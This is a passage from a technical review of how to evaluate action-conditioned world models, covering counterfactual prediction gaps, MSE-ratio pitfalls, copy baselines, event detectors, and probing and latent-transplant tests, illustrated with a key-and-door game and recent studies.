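Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, did this for a small joint-embedding model in a two-dimensional simulation of soft disks and bars. An action pushes the object at a chosen place with a chosen force. The model receives 64×64 images that show the object's density and velocity. At each of 3,000 steps in held-out episodes, one copy of the simulator received the recorded action and the other an action from a different episode. Let F be the simulator, R the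 renderer that draws the image, f the encoder that supplies the training targets, g the predictor and d the number of coordinates in the latent (128). The study compares two quantities:

- target contrast: D_target = (1/d) ‖f(R(F(s, a))) − f(R(F(s, a′)))‖²
- predictor contrast: D_pred = (1/d) ‖g(z, a) − g(z, a′)‖²

The predictor contrast is the squared counterfactual gap divided by d. The target contrast is the value the predictor contrast would have if the predictions were perfect.

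In 41.5% of the pairs, the two images one step later were identical in every pixel, although the particles' positions differed in all of these pairs, typically by less than a thousandth of a pixel. The correct gap for these pairs is zero, so anyone who looked only at the model's predictions would wrongly conclude that it ignored the action. Five steps after the change of action, 32.7% of the pairs were still identical, partly because the simulation damps motion heavily.

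Subramanian therefore looked at the 579 pairs with the most visible differences. For two separately trained models, the median ratio of D_pred to D_target was 0.0051 and 0.0217. Both contrasts are squared, so the predictions moved about 7% and 15% as far as they should have. Each comparison in the study addresses a different explanation for such a weak response:

| Possible explanation | Control | Results for the two models |
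|---|---|---|
| The images hide the effect | Keep only the 579 visible pairs | Ratios of 0.0051 and 0.0217 |
| The predictor's outputs have a smaller scale than the targets | Divide each contrast by the average variance of its latents | Ratios fall to 0.0027 and 0.0116 |
| The predictor barely responds to any input | Keep the action and shift z by as much as the action shifts the target | Squared output changes 190 and 53 times larger than for the action |

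The second control made the ratios smaller because the predictor's outputs varied more than the targets did. The third shows that the predictor can respond strongly to its input, so its weak response is specific to the action. This control is somewhat rough because it shifts z in a random direction. The target latents varied along only about five effective dimensions out of 128 in one model and two in the other, so a random shift mostly moves z away from any latent that a real image would produce. Shifting z by the difference between the latents of two similar real states would be a fairer test.

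These models may also have learned to neglect the action because learning its effect would have lowered the loss by less than 1%. Their average one-step prediction errors were 0.077 and 0.070, while the median target contrasts on the visible pairs were only 0.00041 and 0.00014. Picking up a key and opening a door have far more visible effects, so the result may not carry over to the key game.

A cruder test gave a similar result. Across four training runs, swapping in the wrong action at moments when the command changed altered the prediction error by at most 0.04%. Even a sharp rise in error would have shown little more than that the predictor uses its action input. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) also points out this limit of shuffling tests.

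The study covers one simulator, and only two trained models had the full comparison. All the predictor contrasts are for a single step. Subramanian did not test whether the predictions moved in the right direction or whether a stronger response would improve control.

### Whether the prediction changes in the right direction

A model can respond to an action by the right amount and still predict the wrong outcome. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Case of Mistaken Identity*, tested this with three video models of robots. From each simulator state they tried five actions, including the one a human had demonstrated, holding still, and doing the opposite with the gripper. They compared each predicted change, relative to the demonstrated action, with the change in the simulator:

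| Model | Size of predicted change (true change = 1) | Cosine with true change | Closest to its own action's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2World | 1.23 | 0.59 | 86% |
| Prophet | 0.95 | 0.17 | 61% |
| UWM (measured in latent space) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 74% |

Prophet's changes were almost exactly the right size but mostly in the wrong direction. It moved the robot's arm as commanded, yet could show what a different action would have done to the object. UWM's changes were smaller than the differences between its own random samples.

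Size and direction together determine how useful the response is. Let Δ be the true change and Δ̂ the predicted one, let r be the size of Δ̂ relative to Δ, and let c be the cosine between them. Then

‖Δ̂ − Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖² = 1 + r² − 2rc

A model that ignores the action has r = 0 and scores 1. A model that responds to the action scores lower, and so does better, only if r is less than 2c. With a cosine of 0.17, any response larger than about a third of the true change gives a larger error than ignoring the action, and Prophet's values give a score of 1.58. For a response of 7%, as in one of Subramanian's models, the score must lie between 0.86 and 1.15 whatever the direction, so the error is nearly the same as that of a model that ignores the action.

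Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, use the square root of this quantity as a metric. They first decode the latents into physical positions with a linear probe, so that scores for different models are in the same units. Since the probe also makes errors, they report a floor, which is the score perfectly predicted latents would get after decoding.

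The predictor of TD-MPC2, a model for continuous control, was retrained on different recordings of a robot inserting a peg. Five steps after a small change to one action, the predictor trained on expert recordings scored 1.39 (lower is better), worse than ignoring the change. Adding noise to the expert's actions during data collection reduced the score to 0.75, against a floor of 0.19. The two predictors were much closer on ordinary prediction error, at 0.154 without the noise and 0.120 with it. In a simpler task, pushing a cube, the noise helped less at five steps, lowering the score from 0.72 to 0.62, and hurt at one step, raising it from 0.76 to 1.31.

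This metric doesn't replace the two-by-two comparison, because models that fail in different ways can get the same score. Gaggar and colleagues weight each case by the size of its true change, so the score is the sum of the errors divided by the sum of the true changes. For the door with and without the key, the correct model scores 0. The model in which "unlock" always works is wrong only without the key, and the model that ignores the action is wrong only with the key, so both score 1.

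### Counterfactual separability

Counterfactual separability is a related measure of whether predictions differ more when the outcomes really differ. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, start two rollouts with different action sequences from the same history and record the distance between the predicted latents. The simulator labels whether the two sequences lead to different outcomes, and the measure is the AUROC of the distance as a detector of different outcomes.

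The AUROC depends only on the order of the distances, so multiplying all latents by 10 doesn't change it. This makes models with different latent spaces easier to compare. The AUROC also distinguishes the correct model of the door from the one in which "unlock" always works, if the data include attempts without the key. The correct model predicts a distance of 1 when the outcomes differ and 0 when they match, so its AUROC is 1. The other model predicts a distance of 1 in both cases, so its AUROC is 0.5.

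Zhou and Zhang tested five standard kinds of world model and their own, CLWM, which they trained to separate predictions with different outcomes. In one task a robot pushed an object that could be hidden from view, and in the other an agent navigated a maze with identical-looking corridors.

| Model | Hidden object: separability | Hidden object: success | Maze: separability | Maze: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
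| RSSM with reconstruction | 0.61 | 47.8% | 0.58 | 52.4% |
| RSSM with reward prediction | 0.66 | 55.6% | 0.63 | 58.1% |
| RSSM with a contrastive loss | 0.70 | 58.4% | 0.68 | 61.5% |
| Dreamer-style | 0.69 | 62.9% | 0.67 | 65.7% |
| TD-MPC-style | 0.71 | 65.1% | 0.70 | 67.3% |
| CLWM | 0.84 | 74.6% | 0.86 | 78.9% |

Across the five standard models, separability correlated with planning success at 0.94 for the hidden object and 0.95 for the maze. With only five points, however, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.94 would run from about 0.34 to nearly 1, even if the points were independent. As Zhou and Zhang acknowledge, CLWM's scores are not independent evidence for the metric, because it was trained to do almost the same thing that the metric measures. CLWM was also trained on outcome labels that the other models did not receive, so its better planning may come partly from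 the extra information.

The measure also needs these labels at test time, which usually requires access to the simulator's hidden state. It can't detect whether the model matches outcomes to the right actions, since a model that swaps the outcomes of "unlock" and "wait" keeps the same distances. Action sequences that differ more may also produce both larger latent distances and different outcomes more often, so a model that only copied its actions into the latent could score above 0.5. Comparing the same two actions in both conditions, as in the door example, avoids this problem.

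A third task in the paper, set in a kitchen, comes closest to affordance changes because its outcome labels list which later subtasks are still feasible. Zhou and Zhang report returns for this task but no separability score.

### What would have happened in this very episode

Despite its name, the counterfactual gap compares two interventional predictions. It does not measure what would have happened in a particular episode if the agent had acted differently. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) explains the difference with a boat pushed by a hidden current. Before the boat sets off, a world model can predict where each heading will take it on average over the possible currents, which is an interventional prediction. After the boat has drifted east, one can ask where a different heading would have taken it in that same current. The answer is an individual counterfactual, and it depends on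 what we learned about the current from the drift.

The paper proves that ordinary recordings can't settle such questions in general, however much data there is. Suppose an agent can turn a key left or right in a lock that jams at random. In one version, a jam blocks both directions, and this happens on half the attempts. In the other, every attempt has exactly one direction blocked, left half the time and right the other half. In both versions, each direction works half the time. But if the agent turned left and failed, turning right would also have failed in the first version and would have worked in the second. Each recorded attempt contains only one turn, so the two versions produce statistically identical recordings, and even perfect predictions of those recordings don't show which version is true.

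Further assumptions can fill this gap. If the action and the disturbance simply add up, one can correct the observed outcome by the predicted difference between the actions:

estimate for a′ = observed outcome + g(z, a′) − g(z, a)

Suppose the model predicts that heading north takes the boat 10 metres north and heading west takes it 10 metres west. The boat headed north and ended up 10 metres north and 3 metres east. Adding the unpredicted 3 metres east to the prediction for heading west gives an estimate of 7 metres west. In four simulated physical systems, this correction raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%.

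According to the paper, the method can fail at sudden contacts and when a disturbance scales the effect of the action. A jammed lock is a similar case. If the agent waits, the door stays closed, and a correct model gives "unlock" a 50% chance of opening it. The formula then gives 0 + 0.5 − 0, a half-open door, whether or not the lock was jammed.

This affects how to use simulator forks in games with chance. If a fork copies the random seed along with the state, the same jam occurs in both copies, and comparing them shows the individual counterfactual. A world model cannot predict the jam, so the fair comparison for its gap is with the distribution of outcomes over many forks with new seeds. Sharing random numbers between two rollouts, as Ma and colleagues propose, removes noise from the comparison, but the model then determines how the two outcomes are linked, and that link may not match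 the one in the game.

In a fully deterministic game, the two questions have the same answer once the state is known. The key game is deterministic, but suppose the agent cannot see which of two keys it picked up. A model that has learned the game correctly will then give "unlock" an even chance of working, even though the key the agent holds determines whether the door would have opened in that episode.

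## The MSE ratio and other measures based on prediction error

Prediction error compares a prediction with what really happened, whereas the counterfactual gap compares two predictions. The usual measure is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared difference between predicted and real pixel values, averaged over the image. A model that misses the pickup should make a larger error somewhere, so researchers check whether the error reveals the miss, and they often divide one error by another to compare models. At least three such ratios could be called an "MSE ratio", and a high value is good for only one of them.

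### Three ratios with different meanings

Only the last of these has an established name:

| Ratio | Formula | In the key game | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event ratio | error on event steps / error on other steps | frames after "pick up" against frames after ordinary moves | lower |
| Signal ratio | error with a wrong or missing event signal / error with the right one | the frame without the key, predicted from "wait" and from "pick up" | higher |
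| Degradation ratio | error late in a rollout / error early in it | step 8 against step 1 | lower |

A model that misses events makes larger errors on them, which raises the event ratio, so treating a higher ratio as better would reward the model for missing events. A higher signal ratio is better because the real frame stays fixed and only the model's input changes. If a model uses the action, the wrong action should make its prediction worse. Hristov and colleagues used this design when they reversed the actions on Push-T, though they reported the difference between the errors rather than their ratio.

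Zhang and colleagues report an "SC MSE Ratio" for AGWM, marked as better when higher, but give no formula for it. Without a formula, an MSE ratio of 1.2 could mean that the model's error is 20% larger on events than on ordinary steps, without the event signal than with it, or at the end of a rollout than at the start. If the error on ordinary steps is the numerator, the same ratio means that the error on events is about 17% smaller.

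The signal ratio is related to the counterfactual gap. If the prediction from the right signal is perfect, the extra error from the wrong signal equals the squared gap between the two predictions, divided by the number of pixel values. A high signal ratio therefore has the same limitation as a large gap, because a model in which "unlock" always works can produce either.

The signal ratio also depends on how one removes the signal. AGWM also receives the vector behind its event labels as an input. On KeyDungeon, its error was 0.00495 with the true vector, 0.00576 with the vector frozen at its starting value and 0.01954 with all zeros. The signal ratio is therefore 1.2 for the frozen vector and 3.9 for the zeros. Zhang and colleagues note that the model never saw an all-zero vector in training, so much of the larger ratio may come from the unfamiliar input. A plain RSSM, which has no such vector,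 had an error of 0.00919, less than half of AGWM's error with zeros.

### How much of the image an event changes

The size of an event on screen can matter more to these ratios than whether the model predicted it. The following numbers are illustrative, with colour values from 0 to 1. In a 48×48 image, a key drawn as a 6×6 sprite disappears, and all three colour channels change by 0.8 at those pixels. A model that misses this adds

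(36 / 2,304) × 0.8² = 0.010

to its MSE for that frame. In a 64×64 image, a 3×3 inventory icon changes by 0.5. Missing it adds only

(9 / 4,096) × 0.5² = 0.00055

The event ratio also depends on the background error, which the model makes on every frame for other reasons:

| Background error | Event ratio if the model misses the sprite | Event ratio if it misses the icon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.0 | 1.11 |
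| 0.0001 | 101 | 6.5 |

The model misses the event completely in all four cases. With a background error of 0.005, missing the icon gives a ratio of 1.11, which looks almost perfect. If the model then learns to draw the background better, its ratio rises to 6.5, although its handling of the event hasn't changed. This is the usual problem with a small denominator. Averaging per-episode ratios makes it worse, because one episode with almost no background error can dominate the average. It is safer to report both errors and their difference, which is 0.00055 in both rows.

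The same arithmetic applies to training, since many world models learn by minimising pixel error. If 5% of steps contain the icon event, missing all of them raises the average error by about 0.00003, or roughly half a percent of a background error of 0.005, so minimising the error does little to make the model learn the icon. *Representing Positional Information in Generative World Models for Object Manipulation* (2024) found this kind of failure in Dreamer, which had difficulty predicting the position of targets less than five pixels across. Giving the target a much larger weight in the loss improved its reconstruction and let the agent learn the task.

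### When event steps differ in other ways

When an agent opens a door in a first-person game, the model's error will jump even if it correctly predicted that the door would open, because the room behind the door did not appear in any earlier observation. Other events, such as crafting a tool while standing still, are easier to predict than ordinary steps.

Hristov and colleagues separated these effects for V-JEPA 2 with a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height, which is possible only on the platform, or kept falling, which is possible only through the gap. The model's error was higher for stopping in both settings, so the impossible event had the higher error at the gap, but the possible event had the higher error on the platform. A detector of impossible events that used one error threshold for both settings had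 a balanced accuracy of 80.7% for the gap and 27.1% for the platform. Testing only the gap would have suggested that the error measured physical surprise.

Appearance also affects prediction error. In the same paper, shifting the colours throughout a video lowered V-JEPA 2's error, and repeating a single frame, which removes all motion, raised it on average. So a low or high error alone doesn't show how a model handled an event.

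A model could also render the key pickup perfectly and still predict that the door stays locked for the rest of the rollout, because the key has no effect on the door until the agent tries to open it. Attempts to open the door therefore need to be scored separately.

### What the degradation ratio hides

A degradation ratio can look good because the first prediction was bad. On KeyDungeon, the plain RSSM's error grew from 0.00853 at step 1 to 0.01239 at step 8, a ratio of 1.5. AGWM's error grew from 0.00235 to 0.00905, a ratio of 3.9. AGWM had the worse ratio but the lower error at both steps.

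The ratio also stops rising once a rollout has gone completely wrong. If the model already shows the agent in the wrong room, further mistakes may barely change the number of wrong pixels. The formula also doesn't take events into account, and an eight-step rollout may not contain any. To connect degradation with affordances, one could compare the full error curves of rollouts that include the pickup with those of matched rollouts that don't.

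### Masking the image and matching the steps

One remedy for small events is to score only the part of the image that changes. *WorldGym* (2025) averages the error over a segmented area of a robot video and calls the result semantic MSE. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACWM-Phys*, use a softer version that weights each pixel by its motion:

- m = the largest change at that pixel from the first real frame, over all later frames and colour channels
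- w = 0.01 + m
- masked MSE = Σ w · (predicted − real)² / Σ w

The masked MSE gives a static pixel a weight of 0.01. When a video model of a pole pushing a rope was tested on ropes longer than those in training, the ordinary MSE rose by a factor of 1.5 and the masked MSE by a factor of 4.9. In a similar test on a task with cubes, the ordinary MSE rose slightly while the masked MSE fell from 0.0114 to 0.0075, so the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion.

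This mask includes everything that moves, so in the key game the agent's walk across the screen would count for more than a small icon. The mask also comes only from the real video, so it can miss errors when an attempt fails. If the agent tries the door without the key, the real door stays closed and its pixels get a weight of 0.01, so a model that wrongly shows the door opening is hardly penalised. A better mask for affordances would cover the pixels that differ between two copies of the simulator, one in which the action works and one in which it fails. The same mask can then score both cases.

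Matched steps control for the other differences. For the key pickup, a suitable comparison is picking up a coin of the same size and contrast, which also disappears but unlocks nothing. If the model's error is as large for the coin as for the key, the error comes from drawing a vanishing object and is unrelated to the door. At the door, the comparison is the same attempt with and without the key.

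### Comparing the model with a copied frame

Copying is a strong baseline for images as well as for affordance vectors, because consecutive frames are often nearly identical. Surazhsky, Elovici and Brafman (2026), in *Persistence Floors*, measure how much a model improves on this:

lift = 1 − (model's squared error / copier's squared error)

Perfect predictions score 1, copying scores 0, and predictions worse than copying get a negative score. One navigation model explained 97.94% of the variance in its target, but copying explained 99.62%, so the model's squared error was 5.4 times that of copying.

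They also added a copier to a published comparison of five models on Push-T. DINO-WM easily beat the copier on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, but the other four models did worse than the copier. Noise could explain the difference for the closest of the four, and some of the gap may come from the models' image decoders. Of 14 recent papers that reported prediction quality, 11 gave no simple baseline.

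For events, the copier works best with a mask. In the icon example, if the background error is 0.005 and nothing else on the screen changes, copying has an error of 0.00055 over the whole image. A model that predicts the icon correctly has a lift of −8.1, and one that misses it has −9.1. Both are much worse than copying, but the lift barely separates them. Within the icon's nine pixels, copying has an error of 0.25, and the two models have lifts of 0.98 and −0.02. If the attempt fails and nothing changes, the copier's error is zero and the lift is undefined, so those cases need the masked error itself.

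Surazhsky and colleagues point out that lift can be inflated in latent space. For example, adding a step counter to the latent makes copying less accurate because the counter changes at every step, but the model can easily predict the counter.

### Scoring the event instead of the pixels

One can avoid pixel error by training a detector to recognise open doors in real frames, freezing it, and applying it to the predicted frames. The scores are the share of doors that open in the rollout when they should and the share that open when they shouldn't. Running a separate rollout for each action would recover the affordance set.

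Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, built such detectors for Atari games. Their events are steps on which the agent earns a reward or the game ends, not changes in what it can do. For each 60-step rollout, the detector read the rewards from the imagined frames, and Liu and Tang compared the total return with the real one. They then replaced some of the imagined frames with real ones to find out where the error came from. These are the medians over 44 combinations of world model and game data:

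| Frames replaced | Share of return error removed |
|---|---|
| Around the events | 70% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 17% |
| The same number, with the largest pixel MSE | 15% |

The median event ratio was 0.85, so the models' pixel error was slightly lower on event frames than on other frames. This made the models appear to handle events well, even though events accounted for most of the error in the return.

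The result follows partly from the method, because only the real frames around a missed reward can restore that reward. But the models could instead have predicted rewards that never happened, and replacing the event frames would not have fixed those errors. In 33 of the 44 cases, replacing the event frames removed at least 20 percentage points more of the error than replacing all the other frames together.

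A detector can also distinguish a missed event from a late one. In the game Freeway, a model trained with squared error showed only 9% of rewards at the right step. Counting rewards up to eight steps off raised this to 15%, so most were missing. A diffusion model trained on the same data showed 94% at the right step.

A detector trained on real frames may fail on blurry generated ones. Liu and Tang required an F1 score of at least 0.90 on separate real recordings, but that doesn't rule out failure on generated frames. They therefore repeated the analysis with the world models' own reward predictors, and the event frames again mattered more than random frames in all 25 cases where those predictors were reliable. For a model without an image decoder, a probe on the predicted latents can replace the detector, with the same controls as any other probe.

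### Good images with the wrong object state

In large video models, too, high image quality does not guarantee correct object state. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 9,600 generated videos. Each prompt described an event, such as a cat jumping onto a bed. In the main condition, the camera turned away and later returned, by which time the cat should have been on the bed. A vision-language model scored the object's position and state from 0 to 1, both while the object was in view and after it came back into view. Only 2,073 videos showed the object leaving and returning clearly enough to score.

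Models that produced cleaner images did not reliably produce a more accurate state. Hunyuan WorldPlay scored 0.870 for visual integrity and 0.603 for the object's state after the return, while Gen3C scored 0.749 and 0.640. Enlarging Wan 2.1 from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters barely changed visual integrity (from 0.842 to 0.846) and lowered the state score from 0.657 to 0.621.

Lu and colleagues also varied whether the event moved the object and whether it changed the object in place, for example by folding it or tipping it over. An in-place change lowered the state score after the return by 0.068 on average, while moving the object raised it by 0.038. In-place changes are more like affordance changes, since a door stays where it is when it unlocks.

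These scores do not show that the models forgot the change while the camera was away. For 14 of the 23 models, the average state score was higher after the return than while the object was in view. The two averages cover different sets of videos, but the pattern suggests that many models never carried out the event properly. *Execution Before Memory* (2026) explicitly distinguishes failing to carry out an event from forgetting it. When an agent checked the last frame and revised the instruction, the same frozen video model's score for revealing the requested result rose from 0.147 to 0.492. However, in-place changes lowered the state score in view by only 0.031, which was not statistically significant, so some of the loss may occur while the object is hidden.

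The tests by Lu and colleagues also examine only the generated videos, not the latents. A model could encode that the cat is on the bed and still draw it on the floor, or draw it on the bed only because cats often sit on beds.

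## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A model may not use the information a probe finds, even if the probe succeeds and the model predicts accurately. Testing whether it does requires changing that information in the latent and checking whether the predictions change to match. Under the definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), the network's computation must pass through its representation of the world. The paper leaves the effects of actions to future work.

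### Information that predictions ignore

In a linear world model, the next latent is Az + Ba, where z is the current latent, a is the action, and A and B are matrices. If Av = 0 for some direction v, no later latent depends on what z stores along v, even though a probe can read it perfectly.

Something similar can happen in world models used in practice, which are nonlinear. An encoder may record that there is no key on the floor because the decoder needs this to draw the floor. The part of the network that predicts the door's state may not use this information, and may predict that the door opens whenever the agent presses "unlock". A model can use a fact for one prediction and not for another, so the test has to include the action that depends on the key.

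A probe's weights can also point in a different direction from the change that the key makes to the latent. Suppose a latent has two coordinates, k + n and n, where k is 1 with the key and 0 without it, and n is something unrelated, such as the agent's distance from a wall. A probe can recover k by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Moving the latent along that direction until the probe's output rises by 1 adds (½, −½), which raises k by 1 but also lowers n by ½. Adding (1, 0) changes only k. In matched pairs, (1, 0) is the average difference between latents with and without the key, and this difference is usually a better direction for editing than the probe's weights.

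### Transplanting the key

The most direct edit copies the information from a latent that has it:

1. Take a matched pair from held-out episodes. In both, the agent stands at the locked door with the same frame in view, but only in one, the donor, does it hold the key. The other is the recipient.
2. Check that the unedited model predicts an open door after "unlock" from the donor and a closed door from the recipient. If it doesn't, there is no difference to transplant.
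3. Replace part of the recipient's latent with the donor's: all of it, only h, only z, or only the component along one direction.
4. Roll out "unlock" without new frames, and use a detector for open doors to score the predicted frames.
5. Repeat this over many pairs and count how often the outcome follows the donor.

For a direction u of length 1, step 3 replaces the recipient's latent z_R with

z′ = z_R + [(z_D − z_R) · u] u

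where z_D is the donor's latent. This gives the recipient the donor's value along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged.

In an RSSM, a rollout depends on the past only through h and z, so copying both must reproduce the donor's rollout. Copying both therefore tests the code rather than the model. Liu and Chen ran such a check in their study of two colliding objects, and the copied state reproduced the expected rollout within numerical tolerance in all 1,536 cases. In a transformer, copying the newest token's activations leaves the tokens from the pickup in place, where later layers can still read them. The transplant is also worth repeating on the token embeddings alone, since these accounted for most of the effect in the city-route transplants mentioned earlier.

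Copying only h or only z is more informative, but the test should be run in both directions. Suppose h and z both record that the agent has the key, and either is enough for the model to predict that the door opens. Copying h from the key state into the no-key state then makes the model predict that the door opens. Copying h in the other direction changes nothing, because z still records the key. Anyone who ran only the second test would wrongly conclude that the model ignores h.

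Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, describe an open-source tool for such edits, with adapters for Dreamer, IRIS and joint-embedding models. Their full demonstration used I-JEPA, an image model that takes no actions. The tool scores a transplant by its recovery rate:

(edited − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

If the chance of an open door is 0.95 for the donor, 0.05 for the recipient and 0.50 after the edit, the recovery rate is 0.5. The tool clips this rate to between 0 and 1, which hides edits that push the prediction the wrong way, so it is safer to report the unclipped value too. An average of 0.5 may mean that the door opens fully in half of the pairs or half opens in all of them, which is why step 5 counts outcomes. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies a similar score to a robot's trajectories and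 gives the compared runs the same random noise, as suggested earlier for world models that sample their codes.

A more demanding transplant produces an outcome that occurs in neither original run. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) describes swaps of this kind in transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. The recipient keeps its own operation but receives the donor's state, and the test is whether the network computes the result this combination implies. In the key game, the donor could stand at a red door with a blue key, and the recipient at a blue door with a red key, so neither can open its door. Copying only the key's colour from the donor should make the recipient's door open. Copying the donor's outcome couldn't do this, because the donor's door stays shut.

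### Controls for an edited latent

An edit can change a prediction simply by damaging the latent. The following transplants, all at a red door, help to detect this:

| Donor | Recipient | Action | The door should |
|---|---|---|---|
| red key | no key | unlock | open |
| red key | no key | wait | stay closed |
| no key | red key | unlock | stay closed |
| blue key | no key | unlock | stay closed |
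| red key, different episode | red key | unlock | open |
| no key, different episode | no key | unlock | stay closed |

In the last two rows, the donor and recipient have the same affordance but differ in other ways, such as the route the agent took. If these transplants change what happens at the door, the model is responding to something other than the key.

Edits along one direction need to be compared with edits of the same size along random directions. Two random directions in a 192-dimensional latent typically have a cosine of about 0.07, so a random edit contains very little of the key direction. By luck alone, the edit along the key direction would have a 1 in 100 chance of moving the prediction further towards an open door than each of 99 random edits.

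As in Subramanian's study, though, a random shift may produce a latent unlike any real one. A fairer control shifts the latent by the difference between two real latents with the same affordance, rescaled to the length of the edit being tested.

One can also check directly whether the edited latent is plausible. Challagundla and colleagues' tool includes the Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

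where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of real latents. It measures how far a latent lies from the average, relative to how much real latents vary in that direction. An edit is suspect if its distance exceeds that of, say, 99% of held-out real latents. This won't catch every contradiction, because the covariance describes only linear relationships.

Each part of a DreamerV3 code selects one category, so adding a fraction of a direction to the code produces a mixture that the model never received in training. It is better to edit the recurrent state h, or to edit the category probabilities and sample a new code.

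Another check is whether the edit changes only the result of "unlock" in the rollout, leaving the agent at the door and the walls in place.

### Zhang's shifts in IRIS

Zhang's study of Atari games, published in March 2026, combined probes with edits. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, took the true positions and scores from the console's memory, and fitted linear and MLP probes to the layers of IRIS and DIAMOND. For Breakout, the best layers gave these R² values:

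| Input and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, MLP | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, MLP | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

In Pong, linear probes on the best layers recovered the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Only the ball results can show something the models contributed, because raw pixels are enough to recover the paddle and the score.

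Zhang describes the representations as approximately linear because the MLP outscored the linear probe by at most 0.10 in the best layers. The gap is larger in other layers, such as one of DIAMOND's decoder layers, where the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position and the MLP scored 0.91.

To test whether IRIS uses these directions, Zhang added a multiple α of the probe's normalised weight vector to the hidden states of layer 5 while the model processed Breakout. Zhang then measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions with and without the shift. The divergence rose with α, with the correlations of at least 0.96 mentioned earlier, and Zhang concluded that the model uses the representations. Zhang reports no such test for DIAMOND or for Pong.

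A short calculation shows why almost any direction could produce such a correlation. The KL divergence is zero when α is zero and can't be negative, so for small shifts it grows roughly as

KL ≈ ½ c α²

where c measures how sensitive the predictions are to the direction. Multiplying a variable by a positive constant doesn't change its correlation with anything, so the correlation is the same for a very influential direction and a nearly irrelevant one. For closely and evenly spaced shifts starting at zero, the correlation between α and α² is about 0.97. That is exactly what Zhang reports for the paddle and for both coordinates of the ball.

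Zhang does not report results for shifts along random directions, so the correlations are not evidence that the probe directions are special, though IRIS may still use them. The size of the effect would be a better guide if there were a baseline to compare it with. The divergence at α = 40 was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, which Zhang takes as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle. But normalising the weights removes their scale, so the same α may move the paddle and the ball by different numbers of pixels.

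Both effects are small compared with those Zhang found elsewhere in the paper by replacing whole image tokens. Replacing the most important of the 16 tokens, which covers the score and some of the bricks, gave a divergence above 1. But a token contains everything in its part of the image, so this test can't isolate one property.

### Removing contact and occlusion directions

In *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (June 2026), Liu and Chen compared their edits with random ones. They generated 900 sequences of two moving objects: 300 with free motion, 300 with a collision and 300 in which an object was temporarily hidden. They trained a GRU, a small transformer and a simplified RSSM, each with three random seeds. The models received eight frames of object data instead of images and predicted the next eight frames, without taking any actions.

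A linear probe distinguished the three kinds of sequence with an F1 score of 1.00 for all nine combinations of architecture and seed. Because every score is perfect, the results can't be used to rank the models. The scores may also only reflect how the generator arranges each kind of scene, and a probe on the raw object data would show whether they do.

Liu and Chen then used the probe's weights to define a "contact" direction and an "object permanence" direction. They removed the latent's component along one of these and measured how much the error in the predicted positions rose, either during contact or while an object was hidden. The values for the controls below follow from the differences that they report:

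| What the edit removes | Rise in error during contact | Rise in error while hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Intended direction | 0.00317 | 0.00711 |
| Random direction, matched in size | 0.00135 | 0.00845 |
| Random subspace | 0.00177 | 0.00482 |
| Direction from shuffled labels | 0.00123 | 0.00122 |

Removing the contact direction did more damage than any control, although removing a random direction did 43% as much. For hidden objects, removing the random direction did more damage than removing the intended one. Liu and Chen call the evidence for specificity mixed.

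The result for hidden objects also bears on Zhang's inference. The error rose in all nine cases, and rose further as Liu and Chen removed more of the component. Without the random control, which had a larger effect, these increases would have looked like good evidence that the models use the direction.

Even in the contact result, the rise in error after the edit could mean that the models now predicted a world without the collision, or just that they made worse predictions. Their average error on ordinary test sequences was only about 0.0001 to 0.00025, so the edits probably disrupted them severely. In the simplified RSSM, Liu and Chen decoded the edited latent directly without running the transition again, so that case tests the output layer and not the dynamics.

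### Motion direction in V-JEPA 2

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* reports a much larger difference from random controls. The study used 400 synthetic clips of motion in eight directions and edited V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder. A probe identified the direction of motion with 96% accuracy at layer 4 of 24 and 100% by layer 7. Removing the subspace associated with motion direction at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of the random controls. The ratio was 5.3 on real videos and 54 in a larger version of the encoder.

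How impressive these ratios are depends on how many dimensions the controls remove. The subspace takes up 57% of the latent's 1,024 dimensions, or about 584. Removing that many would probably have a much larger effect than removing one random direction, even if they had nothing to do with motion. A fair control would remove a random subspace of the same size.

The study also tested whether the subspaces carried over to other settings. They aligned only moderately (0.35), but nearly all of the causal effect carried over (0.99). Two edits can therefore differ geometrically and still have almost the same effect, which is a reason to judge an edit by its outcome.

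All the edits are to the encoder, so they test only how the model processes a video it has already received, not whether a predictor uses the direction to predict what happens next.

### Editing a velocity once

Liu and Chen's August 2026 study with colliding objects sets a stricter standard, requiring a single edit to produce the right future. They trained the model on simulated trajectories and on copies in which one object's velocity changed at a chosen moment. For 1,024 pairs, they subtracted the latent for the original trajectory from the latent for the altered one, then found the few directions that best summarised these differences.

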